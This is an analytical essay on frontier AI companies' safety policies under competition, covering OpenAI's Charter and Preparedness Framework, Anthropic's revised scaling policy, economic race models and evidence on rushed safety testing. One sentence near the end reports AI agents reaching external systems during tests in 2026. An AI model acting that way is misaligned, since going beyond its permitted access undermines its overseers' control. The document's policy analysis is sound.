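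Several companies' safety policies take rivals into account. The earliest example, OpenAI's 2018 Charter, runs against the worse-rival argument. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI used the term to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. OpenAI thus accepted that a careful rival might win, though it kept the right to judge who was careful. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

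OpenAI kept this commitment when it restructured its business in 2025, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles that omit the commitment, according to an unsigned commentary, *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). The omission does not clearly withdraw the commitment, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August.

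OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

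These conditions prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but they let it come close. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score eight out of ten, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score three. OpenAI could drop to four. If every other company had the same clause, they could all drop to four, and one careless developer would have lowered the standard for the whole industry. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but only if OpenAI added together the small increases in risk from each company, like the beans taken by Glover's bandits.

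*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism, stated in its title. The framework gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision on its safety group's recommendations. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the highest danger level. But *Path to Astra*, which placed OpenAI's model Astra at that level for cybersecurity on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 announcement.

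The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. In it, the company warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more careful than any rival that prompted it to change its measures.

Anthropic moved furthest, because it had started from the firmest pledge. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic's current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), justifies this by arguing that if one developer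 paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.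 If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case that matters most for the worse-rival argument. The promise for a company in the lead also expires when a rival catches up, even if the model is no safer by then. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. In April, Anthropic clarified on its page about the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

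In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change and takes significant responsibility for it. He points out that earlier versions had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that many people still took the policy as a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic is to blame for this. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong replied that if the pledge had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy, and called the difference "massive".

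*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the independent research centre GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that the policy also needed to change because the old rule discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. Any rule that a company applies to itself has this weakness, and the new version does not remove it. Anthropic would now face similar burdens if it declared that it had a highly capable model and a significant lead.

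### When staying lowers the risk

The worse-rival argument assumes that the same abilities are less dangerous in one company's hands than in another's. Fudenberg and Koh's model rules this out, because the danger there depends only on how far the most capable AI system is ahead of safety knowledge, whoever built it. The assumption is reasonable for some risks, since a careful company may be better at preventing criminals from misusing or stealing its model. It is less obviously true if nobody yet knows how to control a very capable system.

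Even a safer company adds some risk. If its own models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and its presence adds 1 more by making rivals hurry, then staying in the race lowers the total risk only if the company's influence removes more than 3 points. A company that compares itself only with its worst rival leaves out the risk it adds by making others hurry.

A benefit counts only if it would not have happened without the company. Suppose the company credits itself with lowering the risk by 3.1 points: 1.2 for drawing customers away from more dangerous models, 1.5 for safety methods that rivals copied and 0.4 for better laws. If half of the copying and half of the lawmaking would have happened anyway, the reduction is only 2.15 points, and staying raises the risk by a net 0.85 points.

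A company can also stay in the race without leading it. The figures below, which are also invented, show the change in total risk compared with leaving, in percentage points.

| What the company does | Own models | Faster rivals | Influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | +2 | +1 | −4 | −1 |
| Stays a close second | +2 | +0.3 | −3.5 | −1.2 |
| Tests for longer and falls well behind | +1 | +0.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 |

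In this case a close second place is best, but leading would be better if the second-placed company's influence removed 3.2 points instead of 3.5. Amodei writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race so hard. He argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks the standard it sets is still far too low.

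The bottom row is more troubling. Longer tests halve the danger from the company's own models, yet the company does less good overall because it loses influence. By this argument, a careful company should sometimes be less careful. George would face the same problem if he planned to slow the weapons research by working badly, since the laboratory could dismiss him and hire the zealous chemist instead. The more a company has to act like its rivals to keep its place, the less anyone benefits from having it there instead of them.

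A defender of the duty of restraint may object to a company staying in the race, even if this lowers total risk, when it endangers some people while protecting others. The company's model might help attackers shut down hospitals in one country while its influence prevents attacks in another. Patients in the first country could object that the company had traded their safety for someone else's.

### Objections and replies

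Every competitor can make the same argument. Several companies may sincerely believe they are the careful one, and they cannot all be right. Even if most are careful, each has a weaker case for staying than it thinks. Suppose there are four careful companies and one careless one. If a careful company leaves and its customers spread evenly over the others, only a quarter of them go to the careless company.

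The argument can also be correct for every company and still lead to a worse outcome than a joint slowdown would. Suppose two companies are racing and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If either dropped out alone, the risk would rise to 11 percent, because the other would no longer have a competitor pressing it to improve its safety. If both slowed down, the risk would fall to 4 percent. Each is right to stay as long as the other does, but neither can use that as a reason to refuse a joint slowdown. Anthropic accepts this. Its policy says that outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations, and Amodei has called for laws to pace the industry.

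The company judging this argument has a financial interest in accepting it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Even a small bias could change the answer. If a company's influence lowers the risk by 2.4 points but the company overestimates this by a third, it will believe the reduction is 3.2 points. It will then stay in the race thinking that it is lowering the total risk, when it is raising it by 0.6 points.

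Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and its delays in late 2026 are recent examples. These sacrifices are some evidence that the company is sincere, but weaker evidence that it has correctly estimated its effect on other companies, because a sincere company can still overrate its influence.

Finally, the argument sets no limit on acceptable risk. It depends only on how a company compares with its rivals, so it can justify any level of danger as long as someone else would be worse. If a company's models carried a 30 percent risk of disaster and a rival's would carry 35 percent, the argument would still support going ahead. A company could also accept a slightly higher risk with each new model and justify each increase by correctly pointing out that a rival would have accepted more.

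Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This limit is weak, because a company could think safe AI possible in principle, expect to build a dangerous system before anyone worked out how to make it safe, and still carry on. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than a careless rival doesn't limit the danger either, because the rival's safeguards could always get worse. Anthropic's old promise to pause did limit the danger, so its removal matters even if Anthropic never had to keep it.

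### What a company would have to publish

Anthropic already publishes part of what an outsider would need. Its policy requires regular Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are and whether it thinks the benefits to the world justify the risks. For some of these reports, outside reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their disagreements. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Under the policy, they assess whether a report gives enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks. Their reviews mainly check the first number in the sum, the 2 points from the company's own models.

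An independent tester would have to run the same tests on several companies' models and safeguards to check one company's claim that its rivals are less safe. A company can't provide this comparison alone, but it can offer its own models for such tests and publish the results even when it does badly.

The effect on rivals' speed is harder to measure. Before each major release, a company could publish a forecast of when its competitors would reach the same abilities with and without that release. One forecast would prove little, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but a series would show whether the company habitually assumed that rivals were about to catch up anyway. The company could also give an auditor the internal documents in which its managers discussed how competitors would react, because those might contradict its public essays.

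To show influence, Anthropic would need a dated list of the safety practices it introduced, which rivals adopted them and when, and whether those rivals were already working on them. Amodei's account of what recruits tell other companies could become evidence if Anthropic published how many recruits named each practice and how soon rivals adopted it. The list should include practices that nobody copied, and any that rivals weakened after Anthropic weakened its own. The change of February 2026 is a test of this influence, because if Anthropic's example can lead rivals to strengthen their safety practices, it may also lead them to weaken those practices.

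The company would also have to state in advance what would make it stop, in terms that others could check. It could commit not to train a model if the estimated risk exceeded a set level, whatever its rivals did, or to stop if its influence had not produced a particular result by a set date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. A stopping condition in that framework would answer the last objection only if it still applied when a less careful rival was level or ahead.

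## Does competition in fact reduce safety?

Most of the arguments so far depend on whether competition leads AI companies to do less safety work. It probably does sometimes, especially when customers can't see the work, but nobody has measured how often or by how much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AI as capable as people, says that trading safety for speed is "increasingly observable". There is less direct evidence than that suggests, and much of the case rests on mathematical models, experiments with volunteers and studies of other industries.

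### What the models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

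Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If one of *n* equally cautious teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *sε*/*μ*. The lower safety harms it only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/*n*. If *μ* is larger than *n*, the teams choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

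The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, in a race where *μ* is 2, which means skill can be worth up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' strength, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. Reducing hostility between teams would make the race safer. If each team thought a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the 60 percent in the table would fall to 20 percent.

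Adding teams can also reduce the danger. Suppose skill matters far more, with *μ* at 10, and each team knows only its own skill. Going from two teams to five then lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The finding about knowledge also depends on the kind of race. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives almost the opposite result, since hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a safe pace, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed and can respond to a rival's restraint, but only if they can see it.

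In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains if powerful AI is reached. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

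In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make the result safer when there are few firms, because each puts some into precautions, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry of three or four companies, if the model is right about them.

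These models can't show that competition reduces safety in the real industry, because they assume that precautions slow a company down and that being first is worth a great deal. To the extent that safety also attracts customers, as Zuckerberg argues, companies give up less by being careful. The models do show that the number of companies is only one of several influences on safety. How close the race is and how much the winner gains may matter more.

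Economists who study misconduct in general have also reached mixed conclusions. *Competitive Vices*, a 2015 model of firms that can break market rules, predicts that greater competition makes firms invest less in compliance. But in *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) calls a simple link between the two "elusive". Scandals have occurred in markets with many firms and in markets with few. More than 6,600 firms were active in the British market where sellers pushed unsuitable loan insurance on customers, while only 7 to 18 banks set LIBOR, the interest rate at the centre of another scandal.

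Thanassoulis explains the difference partly by how existing firms change their prices when a new firm arrives. In a mass market, they cut prices to win customers back. Their profit margins shrink, so they have less to lose if someone catches them cheating, and misconduct rises. In a niche market, they raise prices for the loyal customers who remain, so their margins grow and misconduct falls.

The effect of competition also depends on the type of misconduct. Thanassoulis's results about niche and mass markets apply to misconduct that people consider calmly. Some acts, especially those that harm somebody directly, provoke an immediate emotional reaction. In the model, markets with many small firms stay free of such acts because the profit is too small to overcome that reaction. Markets with only a few firms can settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct.

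Cancelling a safety test is probably a cool decision, because it has no identifiable victim. It is harder to say whether AI is a mass market. The price of a given ability has fallen very fast, as in a mass market, but a company with a clearly better model can charge more for it, at least until rivals catch up. If the comparison holds, the pressure to cut corners should be strongest when several companies sell nearly the same thing.

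### Experiments with people and AI models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them to act as competing companies. Every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

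A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. If players tied, each faced a risk based on their own choices.

The payoffs explain why racing was tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average about 61 points when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could win by choosing Unsafe once. Even in the 90 percent group, doing so carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earned an average of about 99 points.

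The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. In every group, many players chose Unsafe.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest analysis, for a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, a rival's last Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607). If such a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the probability rises to about 65 percent.

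Being ahead seemed to make players more careful. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis.

The study fits the idea that one company's haste spreads to others, but it is weak evidence that competition reduces safety. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison with people developing the same technology alone. The link between participants' choices may not be causal, since each choice depended on everything earlier in the race. Participants also risked only their own winnings. They might have been more careful if a setback had hurt other people, or less careful because the harm would have fallen on someone else.

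In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game and a version for three to five players. The models behaved differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe. Some could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. The results reveal little about companies, because managers, unlike some of the models, know whether they are ahead. But they are a reason to be wary of using simulated players to predict how a real race would go.

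A much larger project did compare people who were competing with people who weren't. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams around the world to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs on 18,123 randomly assigned participants. Because the organisers collected all the results, nobody could publish only the striking ones.

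On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the competitive group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. The half of the designs that other researchers had rated highest showed no clear effect.

The results also varied more between designs than chance would explain. Competition made behaviour clearly worse in four designs and clearly better in one. The researchers estimated that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If the variation follows a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The project therefore gives little evidence that competition corrupts people in general. It leaves open whether a particular contest does, and none of the participants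 was deciding whether to release a dangerous product worth billions of dollars.

### Protein structures and car inspections

Real races provide evidence of how people compete when the stakes are higher. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A public database records every structure along with objective measures of its quality, so Hill and Stein could check whether rushed work was worse.

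Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that the most promising protein structures attracted more competitors, and that scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that racing was partly responsible, though promising structures might also be harder to work out. This is probably the closest parallel to AI in another field, because the researchers were skilled, they were competing to be first, and quality took time. However, another team can later improve a poor protein structure, whereas an AI model may do its damage before anyone corrects it.

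Vehicle emissions testers have reason to please drivers, who want their cars to pass, while the people who breathe the fumes have no say. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American facilities. Facilities with more competitors had higher pass rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, a study of car inspections in Chile by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, gives clearer evidence that competition causes misconduct and of how large the effect is. Inspectors began to misreport results as soon as competition arrived. When a new firm entered a market, the chance that an older car passed its whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions check alone rose from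 90 percent to about 95 percent, so inspectors failed only about half as many polluting cars as before. Giving each market to a single firm lowered the pass rate without making the service worse.

The closest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator that companies choose and pay. If several evaluators compete for the work, a strict one may lose it to a lenient one. The comparison is looser for an AI company testing its own model, since no customer asks it to skip a test, though customers may still reward the earlier release that skipping one allows.

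There is also evidence that competition makes companies behave better. Research summarized on the business law site CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) found competition to be "an effective deterrent to corporate misconduct". The researchers suggest that competitive threats lead firms to strengthen their commitments to stakeholders, such as customers and employees. This is plausible because people who have been cheated can leave more easily when they have somewhere else to go.

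This result is compatible with the inspection studies. Competition helps customers and workers, who can punish a company by leaving for a rival, but it gives no such power to people who breathe exhaust fumes. Both findings fit the earlier point that customers have more reason to pay for reliability than for the safety of strangers. The inspection studies also suggest that competition can harm third parties, though other industries may be a poor guide to AI.

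### The AI companies' own record

The most direct evidence comes from journalists. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had limited its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to about a week to meet a launch date in May. Employees told the newspaper that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

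In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety evaluations that had previously taken months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release new models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both reports describe what a race that erodes safety would look like from inside a company, and the second names competition as a cause. But they rely mostly on anonymous sources, who may have been the employees unhappiest with the decisions. If OpenAI is right about automation, shorter tests are not necessarily worse, though automated tests can more easily miss a danger that nobody thought to look for.

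Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report the following month. A company that reports late may have run its tests before release and put off only the writing, but outsiders couldn't check the tests before millions of people were using the models.

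Independent assessments show that the general standard was low. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded companies on how well they had prepared to control AI systems at least as capable as people, and Grey and Segerie reproduce the results. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D. Google DeepMind got a D minus, xAI and Meta failed, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored zero. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it may grade harshly.

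The grades can't show that competition is to blame, because nobody knows how a company without rivals would have scored. Anthropic and Meta got very different grades while competing in the same industry at the same time, which suggests that competition isn't the whole explanation. The leading companies generally did better than those trying to catch up, which is what we would expect if falling behind makes companies careless. But the leaders may also have had more money for safety research, or managers who cared more about it.

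In 2026, AI agents reached external systems during tests at more than one company, but such incidents are evidence that competition reduces safety only if an investigation traces them to haste. Companies have also paused work for safety reasons, so competitive pressure does not always override safety.

### What would settle the question

The missing evidence is mostly in the companies' own files. For each model, a researcher would need to know which tests the company planned, which it ran, how many hours of expert work went into them, and whether the company changed the release date. The records would need to go back several years and include models that were never released. Data on total safety spending would not be enough, because a company can double its safety budget and still cut the test that would have found a problem.

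Comparing safety testing in busy and quiet release periods could mislead. Companies may release models in the same month because new chips reached all of them at once, and a minor update needs less testing than a new flagship. It would be better to study models that were already in testing when a rival made a surprise announcement. If companies then dropped planned tests more often than they did for similar models with no such surprise, competition would be the likely cause.

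The number of releases limits what such a study could find. The four large American companies had released 44 models by mid-November. Suppose that half of these faced a surprise from a rival during testing, and that testing times normally vary by about 15 days either way. If competition shortened the tests by ten days on average, one year's data would probably show the effect. A three-day effect would be hard to tell from chance. Researchers would need many more years of records to detect it, and the tests and models would have changed by then.

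Researchers would also have to find out whether the lost days of testing made anyone less safe. Outside testers could run the cancelled tests after release and count the serious faults they found. If they rarely found any, the companies could argue that competition had cut only unnecessary tests. If they often found some, the faults would show how much risk the companies had passed on to other people, at least for dangers that a test can reveal.

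## What one company's restraint achieves

A company that wants to slow the race can hold back first and hope that its rivals follow. Two preprints from autumn 2026 work out what this would achieve in idealised races between companies that care only about their own profits. OpenAI's pauses in the same year offer some evidence from a real race.

### When slowing down pays both firms

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of the two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible), and safety knowledge advances at a rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge.

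A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep to the pace of safety knowledge, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), but neither firm runs any risk.

A stream of profits that grows at a steady rate is worth today's profit divided by the discount rate *r* minus the growth rate. The risk of disaster works like extra discounting. If *λ* is the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur during a race, then pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) and racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*). Pacing is worth at least as much when

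*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the extra growth from racing, so the firms do better by pacing once the hazard exceeds that growth. If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety knowledge, *λ* is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

As an example with invented inputs, suppose time is measured in years, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.15. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. The table gives the value of each course in years of current profit.

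| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | Only pacing |

The second threshold, above which only pacing can last, is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.15 in this example. This is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing to the pace of safety knowledge when its rival will race regardless, because the rival's progress hurts the leader either way. If the hazard is above this threshold, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even alone.

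Faster progress on safety lowers both thresholds. If *g* were 0.8, they would be 0.02 and 0.06. Funding safety research that all companies can use may therefore make it easier for them to hold back.

A pause can also come too late. Models that are already too capable stay dangerous while their makers wait, and waiting reduces growth. With a hazard of 0.10 in the example, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 3.2 years for safety knowledge to catch up. If catching up took longer, both would do better to keep racing.

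These results weaken Velasquez's argument that companies need an enforcer to cooperate on some global goods, because at medium and high levels of danger the firms' own interests can sustain restraint. At low levels, the model gives more support to the view that the race is ordinary competition. But it counts only the firms' losses, so a danger that doesn't worry their shareholders might still be far too large for everyone else.

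### Making the first move

When either racing or pacing can last, a firm can't bring about mutual restraint just by slowing down, because the result depends on what its rival does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead moves only as fast as safety knowledge advances until its rival draws level. If the rival then races on, the leader's profits are worth 0.3396 on the paper's scale, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have made by racing from the start.

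If the rival joins it in pacing, the same formulas give the leader 0.3699, a gain of about 7 percent. A leader unsure whether its rival would follow would therefore do better on average to slow down if it thought the chance was above about 17 percent, compared with one half in the assurance game described earlier. The 17 percent depends on the small lead and the other numbers chosen for the example, and the calculation adds an uncertainty that the paper leaves out. Still, it shows that an unanswered offer of restraint need not bring the ruin Hobbes feared.

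The rival in this example races at full speed until it has caught up, even when it intends to cooperate afterwards. The fact that it keeps racing while the leader slows down therefore doesn't show that the offer has failed.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Its rival can race in response but can't close the gap, because both have the same top speed. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting because it produces a larger lead.

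With the numbers from the earlier example, pacing can survive a lag of about one year if the hazard is 0.06 and almost six years if it is 0.10. If the hazard is above 0.15, pacing can survive any lag, although mutual racing is also possible. If the hazard is below 0.05, no amount of openness is enough to sustain pacing.

### One lab holding back among three

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three identical AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety, chooses a fixed share for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe caused by any lab would wipe out the value of all three.

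The racing labs spend 50 percent on capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent. The chance would fall further, to 4.1 percent, if every lab also raised safety spending to 25 percent.

The rule nearly bans capability research, since each lab can use only 0.06 percent of its computing power for it. The labs still finish because, in the model, their computing power doubles every six months and so grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

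Gan then supposes that only one lab holds back, while the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all do | Portion of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab's restraint therefore achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. But in the top row it still cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent. That 18-point reduction would be an enormous benefit, so the model doesn't support the claim that restraint by one company is pointless.

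The paper's formulas also indicate what a lab would lose by holding back. In the top row, the restrained lab's chance of winning the commercial prize for leading the industry falls from a third to about 1 percent. Its total expected value falls by only about a fifth, because it is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected value more than doubles. Murphy's compliance condition addresses this unfairness, which gives the lab a strong reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

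In the bottom row, the lab finishes about ten months later than it would have by racing. This moderate slowdown reduces its chance of winning the prize to about 19 percent but hardly changes its expected value, and it lowers the risk of catastrophe by seven percentage points. The calculation leaves out the revenue that a real company would lose in the meantime.

If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with what the labs are worth without it, and speed up when the prize is small. The main example is exactly on the boundary, so one lab slowing down slightly has no effect on its rivals.

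The model also bears on the argument that a careful company should stay in the race. With two labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, lower than in any case where one lab holds back alone. But the labs in the model are equally dangerous at any given speed, so it can't show what would happen if the safest lab left.

### The prize and the unpriced danger

The labs race for two separate reasons. First, each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Second, the labs are competing for a prize. If every lab arrived a month sooner, no lab's chance of winning would change, but a lab that arrives a month before the others takes part of their chance.

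Gan measures both forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before the labs accept it. Under a common rule, a delay only makes profits arrive later, a loss of 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab also loses part of its chance of the prize, worth another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. Because it counts only a third of the reduction in danger, it will wait a month only if doing so cuts the total hazard by at least three times that loss, or about 8.3 percentage points.

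Removing the contest would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. If labs instead counted all the danger their research added but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33 percent. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 percent if it is removed after labs count all the danger, because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger make each other worse.

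The distinction matters for Heath's market failures approach, under which the unpriced harm is wrong but the contest is not. In this model, labs that accounted for all the danger to the industry would still race much faster than the common rule allows. A lab that followed Heath would also have to count the danger to the public, which neither calculation includes. It might go much slower, but it would still gain by going faster than its rivals.

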